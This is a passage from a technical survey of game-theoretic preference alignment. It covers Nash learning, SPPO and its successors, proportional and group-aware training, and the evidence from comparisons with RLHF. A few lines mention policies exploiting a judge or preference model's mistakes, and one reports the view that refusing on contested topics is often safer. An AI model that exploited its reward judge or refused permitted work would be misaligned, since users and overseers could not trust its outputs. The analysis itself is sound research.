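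Standard RLHF gives A exactly 60% of the time if its KL weight is 1. The fitted score gap is log 1.5, so the policy's odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as the ratio of the two groups. This works for any split between two answers, while the equilibrium policy needs a different τ for each one:

| Share who prefer A | Equilibrium policy, τ = 0.247 | RLHF, KL weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
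| 70% | 69% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 99% | 88% | 99% |

When preferences are moderately split, the equilibrium policy is close to proportional, but it gives small minorities more than their proportional share. Even if everyone preferred A, it would still produce B 12% of the time.

Changing the KL weight, the reference policy or the number of responses can also break RLHF's exact match. As with DPO, a KL weight of 0.1 raises A's share to 98%. If the reference policy already gives A 90% of the time, a KL weight of 1 raises that to 93%. In the earlier population with three responses, where 60% rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, RLHF with a KL weight of 1 and a uniform reference policy gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although only 40% of people rank B first and nobody ranks C first.

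### Which payoffs follow the majority

Preference matching means giving each response a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. Shi and colleagues ask whether any of their alternative payoffs can achieve this. They write the payoff as Ψ(t), where t is the win rate and Ψ can be almost any function. They first work out which choices of Ψ respect majorities.

Their results use two standards from voting theory. A method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It is Smith consistent if it only gives responses from the Smith set, the smallest group that beats everything outside it. Assuming no exact ties, the conditions are:

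| What the equilibrium policy does | What Ψ must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½ |
| Also mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | The same, plus Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Stays within the Smith set | The same, with Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) exactly equal to 2Ψ(½) |

The last two rows also assume that Ψ has no jump at ½. The condition for Condorcet consistency is weak, since the payoff only has to be on the correct side of its value for a tie. Smith consistency also requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss. The plain win rate meets all these conditions. If the win rate were squared, the policy would still pick a Condorcet winner when one exists and mix responses when none does, but it could use responses from outside the Smith set.

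When 60% of people prefer one of two answers and 40% prefer the other, the majority's choice is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent game gives it all the probability and gives the minority's choice none.

### Why no payoff matches every split

Shi and colleagues then drop the majority conditions and look for any payoff that produces preference matching. Let π\* be the target policy, which gives every response a positive probability. The payoff for response i against response j is f(π\*ᵢ/π\*ⱼ), where f is a smooth function, and every response has payoff C against itself. Neither f nor C may depend on the number of responses. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this form covers every smooth function of the win rate, because the win rate depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities.

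They prove that no such payoff makes π\* the only equilibrium policy for every possible target. If π\* is the only equilibrium policy, it must earn the same average payoff against every response an opponent could give. Now change the target slightly by moving a little probability from one response to another. The payoffs against all the responses must stay equal, and this has to hold for every small change to every target. Only functions of the form

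f(x) = a log x + b + c/x

pass that test. Substituting this form back in, the average payoff against response j is

a constant − a log π\*ⱼ + (C − b + c(n − 1)) π\*ⱼ

where n is the number of responses. It is the same for every j only if a is 0 and C equals b − c(n − 1). Since C can't depend on n, c must also be 0. Every payoff is then the same constant, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

The payoff would have to depend on the number of possible responses. With exactly two answers, A and B, and a 60–40 split between them, one payoff that works is 1 when both players give the same answer, −0.67 for A against B and −1.5 for B against A. The 60–40 policy then averages zero against either answer. But a language model's developers don't know how many responses are possible. They also don't know the target probabilities, only the ratios they can estimate from comparisons.

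The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty. A game with the penalty has the same solution as RLHF if the payoff is the log odds of winning, the reference policy is uniform, and the KL weight is 1. This solution achieves preference matching whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### Estimating each response's share

A developer who knew everyone's favorite response could draw a person at random and give that person's favorite. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and it produces each response in proportion to the share of people who favor it. But pairwise win rates aren't enough to carry it out, because different favorites can produce the same win rates. Suppose half of the people rank A over B over C and half rank them in the opposite order. Every comparison is a tie, and the favorites are A and C. If half instead rank A over C over B and the rest rank B over C over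 A, every comparison is still a tie, but the favorites are A and B.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets an upper limit on the share of people whose favorite is a given response. These people pick that response in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival. The paper's rule gives each response a probability proportional to this lowest win rate.

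In the 60–40 example, the rule gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. It also matches the true shares in the three-response population where RLHF gave 38%, 51% and 11%, because the lowest win rates there are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. But when every comparison is a tie, the rule gives each of three responses a third of the time, including the one that nobody favors.

The rule's guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. The lowest win rates of any two responses add up to at most one, so those of M responses add up to at most M/2. Each response therefore gets at least 2/M times the share of people who like it best, which is a fifth of its proper share with ten responses and 0.2% with a thousand. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee more.

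Proportional representation also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, since even weak proportionality requires giving B some probability. Kim and colleagues let developers balance the two by multiplying each response's lowest win rate u by exp(s · u). The policy gives A 60% of the time when s is 0 and 92% of the time when s is 10.

The rule was tested on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people, then used to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. The representation score in the table is the lowest ratio, across all responses, of the policy's probability for a response to the share of people who favor it. A perfect score is 1.

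| Test | Method | Win rate | Representation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 movies | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| 20 movies | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| 20 movies | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| 10 colors, Qwen | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| 10 colors, Qwen | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise, Qwen | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise, Qwen | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |
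| Writing style, Qwen | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| Writing style, Qwen | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |

The win rates are measured against a random choice of movie or the original Qwen model. In the movie test, the proportional rule lowers the win rate by about 18 points, which is a steep trade-off. The language model results are weaker evidence. Applying the rule exactly to ten colors would guarantee a score of at least 0.2, so the trained model, which scored 0.09, didn't follow the rule closely. In the last two tests, GPT-4.1 both made the comparisons and sorted the trained model's responses into groups. The gain on expertise is also too small to mean much.

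The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with 40% of the people cannot raise its favorite's probability above 70%. In the movie test, one group's misreporting raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with s = 1.

### Several reward models instead of one

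Another approach is to train a small set of reward models that disagree with each other about as often as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60–40 example, a model that scores A higher would have a weight of 0.6 and one that scores B higher would have a weight of 0.4.

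Each reward model then trains its own policy. A chatbot could show the user answers from several policies, choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick one at random according to the weights. If each policy always gave the answer its reward model scores highest, random selection would produce the 60–40 split.

Like an opinion poll, the set can be small even when the population is large. If each reward model copies one randomly chosen annotator, the average squared gap between the models' vote and the population's is at most 1/(4k) for k models, whatever the population's size. So 25 models are enough for a typical gap of 10 percentage points or less. In practice nobody knows an annotator's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one at a time. The first fits the annotators' vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining errors.

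Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets with several judgments per comparison. The judgments came from human annotators in three datasets and from existing models' scores in the fourth. On new prompts, two to four reward models together matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. This is a weak baseline, since such a model has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has none. A Bradley-Terry model can't, however, provide two coherent points of view to train separate policies on. The eight models in each set did rank responses differently, but Halpern and colleagues didn't train policies with them.

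The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so its reward models may not correspond to real groups. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can drop models with extreme views without losing much calibration. They intend this to guard against undesirable views, but it could also remove a minority's views. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else about everything, a model of their preferences disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model of the majority's preferences. A rule that drops any model with more than five times the lowest rate of disagreement would remove the minority's model.

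### Training for the worst-off group

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which models the population as a mixture of groups and trains the policy to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. This doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. If one group prefers answer A, the other prefers B, and everyone values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, a policy that gives A with probability p gives A's supporters an average satisfaction of p and B's supporters 1 − p. The lower of the two is highest when p is 50%, whether the groups split the population 60–40 or 99–1.

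Group Robust Preference Optimization, from the same year, tells the policy which group a user belongs to and minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group:

min over π, max over groups k: DPO loss of π on group k

Training gives more weight to groups with higher losses. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose preferences are hard to predict can keep the largest loss throughout, and that the objective then does nothing to help a group with a smaller loss that the policy could serve much better.

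A 2026 method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami instead sets a minimum level of satisfaction for each protected group. It maximizes average satisfaction across the whole population, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, subject to those minimums. With the same values of 1 and 0, no penalty and a minimum of 0.3 for B's supporters, the policy would give A 70% of the time. Someone has to decide which groups to protect and how high to set the minimum, and the method needs separate comparisons from each protected group.

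Games can also represent groups, but SPPO's self-play doesn't, because both players learn from the same pooled preferences. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a game with one player for each party. Each player has its own set of policies and its own measure of success, and the solution is again a Nash equilibrium.

According to Cai and colleagues, research on such games has mostly studied strategic reporting, where a party misstates its preferences to influence the final model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and developers add up how strongly people say they feel. If everyone reports a strength of 1, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If B's supporters exaggerate and report a strength of 2, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Several of the methods in the survey are designed to make honest reporting the best strategy. Representing minorities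 fairly requires honest reporting, but developers must still decide how much weight each group should have.

### Different answers for different users

All the policies in the 60–40 example so far give every user the same mix of answers. If a chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give A to one group and B to the other, so everyone gets the answer they prefer. Brodkey and colleagues developed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for chatbots that have this information, for example from a user's settings or saved memories.

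Groups that don't overlap are easy to handle, since developers can run Nash learning separately on each one. But a user may be an expert, a parent and over 60 all at once, and a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could mean up to 1,024 policies. GLHF keeps one policy and one weight for each group:

1. For each user, it mixes the policies of all the groups the user belongs to, according to their weights.
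2. The user compares two responses.
3. Each of those groups' policies shifts toward the winning response. A group's weight rises if its own policy would have done better than the mixture.
4. After training, the final policy is the average of the mixtures from every round.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats the resulting policy by more than a small margin within any of the groups. Each group then has the same worst-case bound on distortion that Nash learning provides for the whole population. The margin depends on how many of a group's members took part, so a group with 4% of the population needs ten times as many total comparisons as one with 40% to reach the same margin. The guarantee doesn't cover a minority within a group. If group membership doesn't indicate who prefers B, the policy can't serve those people separately.

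The tests of GLHF used the coffee ratings described earlier and simulated ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the simulated ratings by playing 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group when choices have no noise. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as the best fixed policy for that group.

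| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Nearly all of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning comes from the group information, since without it the same algorithm does little better than Nash learning. In the coffee test, Nash learning produced higher average satisfaction than random choice, but lower satisfaction for several of the six groups. This is direct evidence, from real people's ratings, that an equilibrium policy can help the population on average while making some groups worse off. The size of the effect may not be typical, because Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the data and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average.

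### When following the majority is defensible

Supporters of Nash learning can reply that the equilibrium policy mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey of social choice and AI, describe this mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement. Shi and colleagues say more cautiously that such a method preserves diversity "at least partially". But the mixture need not give each group its preferred response in proportion to its size, as the game with unequal majorities showed, and a lasting 60–40 split produces no mixture.

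A stronger reply is that proportional answers can leave fewer people satisfied. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and B the rest, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The chance of getting the preferred answer rises from zero to 40% for B's supporters, but it falls by 40 points for A's supporters, who are more numerous. More accurate training can't settle whether that exchange is fair, because that is a moral question.

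Proportional answering is wrong for questions of fact. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer that contains a common misconception, users shouldn't receive it 40% of the time. In the test about the sky, two of the six answers were factually wrong, so random choice gave a wrong answer a third of the time, which partly explains why it did so badly. Pairwise calibration would have the same problem if it treated annotators' mistakes as points of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also say that for highly contested or sensitive topics, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting public opinion.

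Training won't necessarily produce a neutral answer either. Suppose answer C presents both sides, and everyone ranks it second. C loses to A by 60% to 40%, so the equilibrium policy still always gives A. The proportional rule gives C only 29% of the time. Max-min training is the best of these methods at finding a compromise, because it would always give C if people valued C more than half as much as their favorite answer.

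### What annotators' identities would reveal

If 100 questions each divide users 60–40 and the same 40% are in the minority every time, a policy that follows the majority never gives them the answer they prefer. If people's views on one question are unrelated to their views on the next, nearly everyone gets their preferred answer to about 60 of the 100 questions. Following the majority is much easier to defend in the second case, but the pooled comparisons look the same in both. Only data that links each person's choices across questions can distinguish them.

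Such data could identify each annotator by a random code instead of a name, and should cover many prompts per person. Annotators should also pick their favorite from several responses to the same prompt, because pairwise comparisons can't reveal what share of annotators likes each response best, which is what a proportional method tries to match. Testing a method like GLHF would also require the kind of information about annotators that a chatbot could actually have about its users.

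*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a further reason to record how long people take to choose. It studies a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples of that person's choices. The paper proves, for a simple one-layer version of the model, that choices alone can leave a lasting error in its predictions. It also proves that response times can remove this error. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for a person, enough varied choices determine that person's relative scores, so response times may matter most when each annotator makes only a few comparisons.

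With this data, researchers could train RLHF, Nash learning, the proportional rule and a calibrated set of reward models on the same comparisons, with the codes removed. They would then count how often each new person gets a response they favor, and examine the people who get one least often. If Nash learning left the same people dissatisfied across unrelated prompts and the proportional rule did not, the case for proportional training would be strong, at least for matters of taste and opinion. If every method left about the same number of people dissatisfied, developers would do better to work on recognizing what each user wants.

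## Whether training reaches the equilibrium and beats standard RLHF

The findings on average satisfaction and minorities describe the equilibrium policy, which training may never produce. Wu and colleagues' theorem for SPPO covers the average of the policies from every round, but developers release the policy from the last round. Several later methods have proofs for the last policy, but under conditions that are hard to meet with a language model.

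### Why the last policy can circle the equilibrium

In the three-person cycle, where the equilibrium is an even mix of the three responses, the exact SPPO update never brings the policy closer to that mix. The even mix wins exactly half the time against any opponent, and this gives a simple formula for the change in distance from one round to the next:

KL(even mix ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(even mix ‖ πₜ) + log Zₜ − η/2

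Zₜ is the normalizing sum from the SPPO update, and its log exceeds η/2 unless every response has a win rate of one half. The distance therefore grows in every round unless the policy is already at the even mix. In the earlier worked example, which started from 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance rose from 0.0702 to 0.0708.

Each response gains and loses probability in turn, so the policy circles the even mix, and the average of all the policies still approaches it. A smaller step size slows the policy's drift away from the even mix without reversing it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, saw a similar problem in Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker, where common reinforcement learning algorithms left the last policy far from the equilibrium.

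A developer could release the average by storing every version of the model and choosing one at random for each response. SPPO usually runs for three rounds, so this would require storing only three models. But the theorem's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so an average over three rounds comes with almost no guarantee.

Averaging the models' weights takes fewer computing resources, though the theorem doesn't cover it. Munos and colleagues tried a running average of the weights in two settings of a text-summarization experiment. The averaged model beat the final model 66% of the time in one setting and 48% in the other.

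### Nash-MD's mixture opponent

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, is meant to make the last policy usable. It aims for the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of weight τ. Each round first mixes the current policy πₜ with the reference policy π₀, then updates the mixture:

mₜ(y) = πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ) / Nₜ

πₜ₊₁(y) = mₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mₜ)) / Zₜ

Nₜ and Zₜ make the probabilities add up to one. The second line is the SPPO update with mₜ in place of πₜ, so the mixture is both the starting point and the opponent.

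With the same cycle and starting policy, η = 1, τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each response a third of the time, the mixture is 48.3%, 30.5% and 21.2%, a little more even than the starting policy. After the update, the policy is 49.0%, 29.1% and 21.8%, and its distance from the even mix has fallen from 0.070 to 0.057.

Munos and colleagues prove that in every round

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + 2η²

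where π\* is the penalized equilibrium. The first term is the pull toward the equilibrium, and the second allows for error from taking steps of a finite size. With a fixed step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. If the steps shrink at the right rate, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 updates to guarantee a distance of 0.1. At τ = 0.01, it takes about 800,000. A weaker penalty therefore gives a target closer to the original game's equilibrium, but a much slower guarantee.

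Sampling from the mixture is awkward because nobody can compute Nₜ for all possible responses. In practice, developers run both models and mix their predictions one token at a time. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that this isn't the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

### Other routes to a usable last policy

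INPO also starts each update from the mixture, but its opponent is the current policy. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, who adapt the method to image generators, write the update as

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

in the notation used here. INPO trains on the difference between two responses, which cancels the normalizing sum as in DPO. It therefore needs no sampling from a mixture. Its last policy has a guarantee similar to Nash-MD's, but Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, note that the proof assumes the policy stays fairly close to the reference policy throughout training, which nobody has verified.

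Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) trains in stages, each with a fixed reference policy that acts as a "magnet". Within a stage, each update shrinks the distance to that stage's penalized equilibrium by a constant factor. The resulting policy becomes the magnet for the next stage. Wang and colleagues prove that each stage's equilibrium is strictly closer to an equilibrium of the unpenalized game than the previous stage's, unless the previous one was already an equilibrium of that game. Their proof does not bound the number of stages. Because it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium, the practical version replaces the magnet after a fixed number of updates.

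EGPO makes a trial update, measures every response's win rate against the trial policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates to make the real update. In a cycle, this lets the policy respond to its opponent's likely next step. Each update multiplies the distance to the penalized equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ. Noisy win rates add a fixed amount of error but don't slow the progress.

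The catch is the largest step size the proof allows, which is

η = 1/(τ + 2n + 1)

where n is the number of possible responses. With τ at 0.1 and three responses, each update removes at least 1.4% of the distance. With a thousand responses, it removes at least 0.005%, and halving the distance could take about 14,000 updates. A language model has vastly more than a thousand possible responses. Zhou and colleagues also prove that EGPO can approach the unpenalized equilibrium, but only from a reference policy that gives every possible response equal probability. For a language model, that would mean starting from gibberish.

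These analyses treat each response's probability as if training could adjust it separately, but in a neural network, changing one response's probability changes many others. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. For plain self-play, they can guarantee convergence only if the KL penalty is strong enough. They therefore train in stages and add a second penalty for moving away from the previous stage's policy. This makes each stage's game easier to solve, and because the original reference policy stays the same, the stages lead to the equilibrium of the original penalized game.

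The proof still relies on assumptions about how the network responds to training, and it requires batches that grow as training continues. For a policy that responds to many prompts, the number of comparisons can grow with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the remaining error, so cutting the error to a tenth could take 10,000 times as many comparisons. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with a slowly updated copy of the model.

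RSPO is the simplest change. It adds a penalty for leaving the original model to SPPO's squared loss:

RSPO loss = SPPO loss + λ · R(π, π₀)

R can be any of several distance measures, and λ sets its weight. The guarantee for the last policy comes from the same 2022 theorem that Wang and colleagues use for each stage of MPO.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Convergence rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
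| SPPO | Average policy, unpenalized game | 1/√T | Several responses per prompt, compared in pairs |
| Nash-MD | Last policy, penalized game | 1/T | Two models run for every token the opponent writes |
| INPO | Last policy, penalized game | 1/T, if the policy stays near the reference | Previous model and reference model both needed in training |
| MPO | Last policy, penalized game in each stage; unpenalized game eventually | Constant factor per update within a stage; no rate for the stages | A new reference model for each stage |
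| EGPO | Last policy, penalized game | Constant factor per update | Two updates for every step forward |
| Proximal point | Last policy, penalized game, for some neural networks | About 1/ε² updates for an error of ε | An extra copy of the model and growing batches |
| RSPO | Last policy, game with the chosen penalty | Same theorem as each stage of MPO | One more term to compute and tune |

### Which equilibrium to aim for

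MPO and RSPO reflect opposite views of the penalty. Wang and colleagues object that a penalized equilibrium doesn't show what people prefer, because the penalty pulls it toward the reference policy. *RSPO* argues that the preference model may be accurate only for responses like those the original model writes, so a policy that drifts too far will exploit the preference model's mistakes. The first argument is convincing if the preference model is accurate everywhere, but PairRM isn't, because it favors long answers.

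The experiments don't settle the question. In an ablation on safety training, MPO did better when it replaced the reference policy regularly than when it kept the original one. But SPPO, whose reference policy also moves every round, stopped improving after three rounds when *RSPO* extended it to nine. Its best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.2%. Adding a penalty toward the original Mistral-7B model raised the result well above that:

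| Penalty on leaving the original model | Length-controlled win rate after three rounds | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), grows when the policy gives responses that the original model rarely gives. The reverse penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), grows when the policy stops giving responses that the original model often gives. When the reverse penalty was used alone, strengthening it made answers shorter and lowered the win rate.

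The usual penalty for moving away from the original model increases variety, although researchers often associate it with less variety. *RSPO* suggests that the original model already has several different ways of answering, and staying near it preserves them. Without the penalty, nothing in self-play favors keeping several equally good responses, and in a simulated example it collapsed onto one.

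The win rate rose less for other models, from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. *RSPO* ran SPPO with its default settings but tuned the penalty for each model, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning. But RSPO's 35.4% win rate with Mistral also beats the 32.1% of SimPO, a strong method that trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

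### Nash-style training against standard RLHF

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with standard RLHF on summarizing Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They varied how much of the opponent's mixture came from the original model:

| Original model's share of the opponent | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
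| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (the original model) | 14.8% |

Plain self-play and RLHF performed about equally well, and the best mixture won 60% of comparisons against RLHF. Results varied unevenly for mixtures between 12.5% and 50%, which suggests a fair amount of noise, so the top result probably overstates the advantage. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they warn against taking the experiment as proof that either method is better. RLHF used a reward model and Nash-MD used a preference model, so a difference in accuracy between the two models could also have affected the result.

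Calandriello and colleagues ran a more carefully tuned comparison on summarization, using policies with 770 million parameters and reward and preference models with 3 billion. They also tested online IPO, which samples pairs of responses from the current model, uses a preference model to choose between them, and applies the IPO loss. They prove that its average update is identical to that of self-play in the penalized game, so online IPO is a Nash method even though its loss closely resembles DPO's.

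PaLM 2 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per comparison, and every method ran with three random seeds:

| Method | Designed to find an equilibrium? | Win rate against RLHF | Online IPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Yes | 79.1% | – |
| IPO-MD (IPO loss, responses from a mixture) | Yes | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Nash-MD | Yes | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| SLiC | No | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO | No | 72.7% | 60.8% |

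SLiC is similar to DPO but stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. SLiC and online DPO beat RLHF about as often as Nash-MD did, so looking for an equilibrium can't explain most of the advantage over RLHF. All five methods used the preference model, while RLHF used the reward model.

The choice of loss also matters. Online IPO won 62% of its comparisons with Nash-MD, even though the two have closely related targets. Calandriello and colleagues point out that online IPO learns from both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD changes the probability of only one, which can make Nash-MD's updates noisier.

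The RLHF model was also at a disadvantage. Calandriello and colleagues tried six KL weights for it and kept the version that did best against the original model after 10,000 training steps. For online IPO, DPO and SLiC, they searched 75 candidates each, covering five KL weights and checkpoints up to step 30,000, and kept the one that did best against that RLHF model. The final test used different prompts, but this procedure still favors methods that happen to beat one fixed opponent. The 79% is therefore weak evidence about how online IPO would do against an RLHF model with the same amount of tuning.

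### Nash methods against online DPO and each other

Online DPO is a demanding baseline because it uses fresh responses and a trained judge, though it doesn't try to find an equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with three methods, using a 2-billion-parameter preference model, and had a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judge the results. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO. Both leads were statistically significant, with a margin of error of 1.7 points for each.

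Online DPO also beat online IPO, by 52.8% to 47.2%, the opposite of what Calandriello and colleagues found. The two teams used different models, data and settings, and the conflicting results suggest that these choices matter more than whether a method is designed to reach an equilibrium.

Tiapkin and colleagues also tested the methods on an artificial game whose preferences no set of scores can represent. Online DPO diverged, and Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. Yet online DPO came a close second in the language-model test, most likely because preference cycles play only a small part in that test. Fewer training steps or a stronger pull toward the original model could also hide the problem.

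Zhou and colleagues' experiment is less independent because they used the same judge in training and in the final test. They trained a Gemma-2-2B model as the judge and treated its choices as the true preferences. Their policies started from the same base model and trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. EGPO won about 77% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time and MPO 51% to 53%.

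Using the same judge is reasonable for checking how well an algorithm optimizes a given set of preferences. But it can't show whether the policy has learned to exploit the judge, and it is weak evidence of what people would choose. Zhou and colleagues also selected each method's two best checkpoints by win rate under this judge.

They see evidence of non-transitive preferences because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the original model. These results don't form a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the original. The same pattern can occur when a method wins narrowly on many prompts and loses heavily on a few.

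| Study | Policy model | Final judge | Same judge in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | T5X | PaLM 2 Large | No |
| Calandriello and colleagues | T5X, 770 million parameters | PaLM 2 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | GPT-4o and a safety scoring model | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B preference model | Yes |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | No |
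| *RSPO* | Mistral-7B, Llama-8B and Gemma | AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | No |

Wang and colleagues' safety test shows why it is useful to have an opponent that changes during training. After three rounds, GPT-4o judged MPO's answers better than the original model's 79.5% of the time and worse 9.6% of the time, with ties in the rest. With a fixed opponent and the same number of prompts, MPO won only 30.1% of comparisons and tied 54.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to its opponent, much as an RLHF policy can overfit to its reward model. The benefits were less clear outside safety. Over four rounds with Llama-3-8B, the average score on six general benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, but the score on one of them, a test of multistep reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

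Among these results, only *RSPO*'s Self-BLEU scores measure the variety of a model's responses. None of the win rates shows how satisfied different groups of people are, because each comes from one AI judge. A method could gain the same several points by pleasing only the majority more often as by pleasing everyone more often.

Beating a handful of rivals also doesn't show that a policy has reached the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues describe a better measure, the duality gap. In the game without a KL penalty, this is the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. If the strongest opponent wins 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and at the equilibrium it is zero. Researchers can't search every possible language model for the strongest opponent, but they could train a new policy solely to beat the finished one. If the new policy won easily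 under the same preference model and KL penalty, the finished policy would be far from the equilibrium. If it didn't win, that would be weaker evidence that the finished policy is close to the equilibrium, because the new policy might have trained badly.

### How much depends on the prompts

The choice of training prompts can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (October 2025) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. The model writes five responses to each prompt, a standard reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst. The paper uses "self-play" in a broad sense, since this procedure involves no game between policies and no pairwise judge.

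They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and counted the prompt as difficult if the average score was low. The hardest quarter of the prompts produced worse models than equally large samples from the rest:

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts | All prompts | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% | 34.4% | 38.9% |
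| Mistral-7B | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 29.2% | 31.4% |

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on all of them. A random 30% did slightly worse than the full set, so the gain came from which prompts were kept. Arena-Hard scores also rose, from 38.8 to 40.1 for Tulu and from 21.2 to 23.1 for Mistral.

Xiao and colleagues also tried ordering the prompts from easy to hard, sampling 20 responses instead of five for the hard prompts, and taking the preferred response from a 70-billion-parameter model, but none of these made the hard prompts useful. With the more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hard and easy prompts were almost equally useful (34.3% and 34.8%), so the problem may disappear as models improve.

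Choosing easier prompts added 2 to 5 points without changing the algorithm, about as much as many of the gaps between Nash methods and their baselines. Comparisons therefore need to use the same prompts for every method. Dropping prompts is also risky when people's preferences differ. A reward model trained on pooled choices may give low scores to every answer to a divisive question, and removing such questions would leave the model with less training where disagreement matters most.

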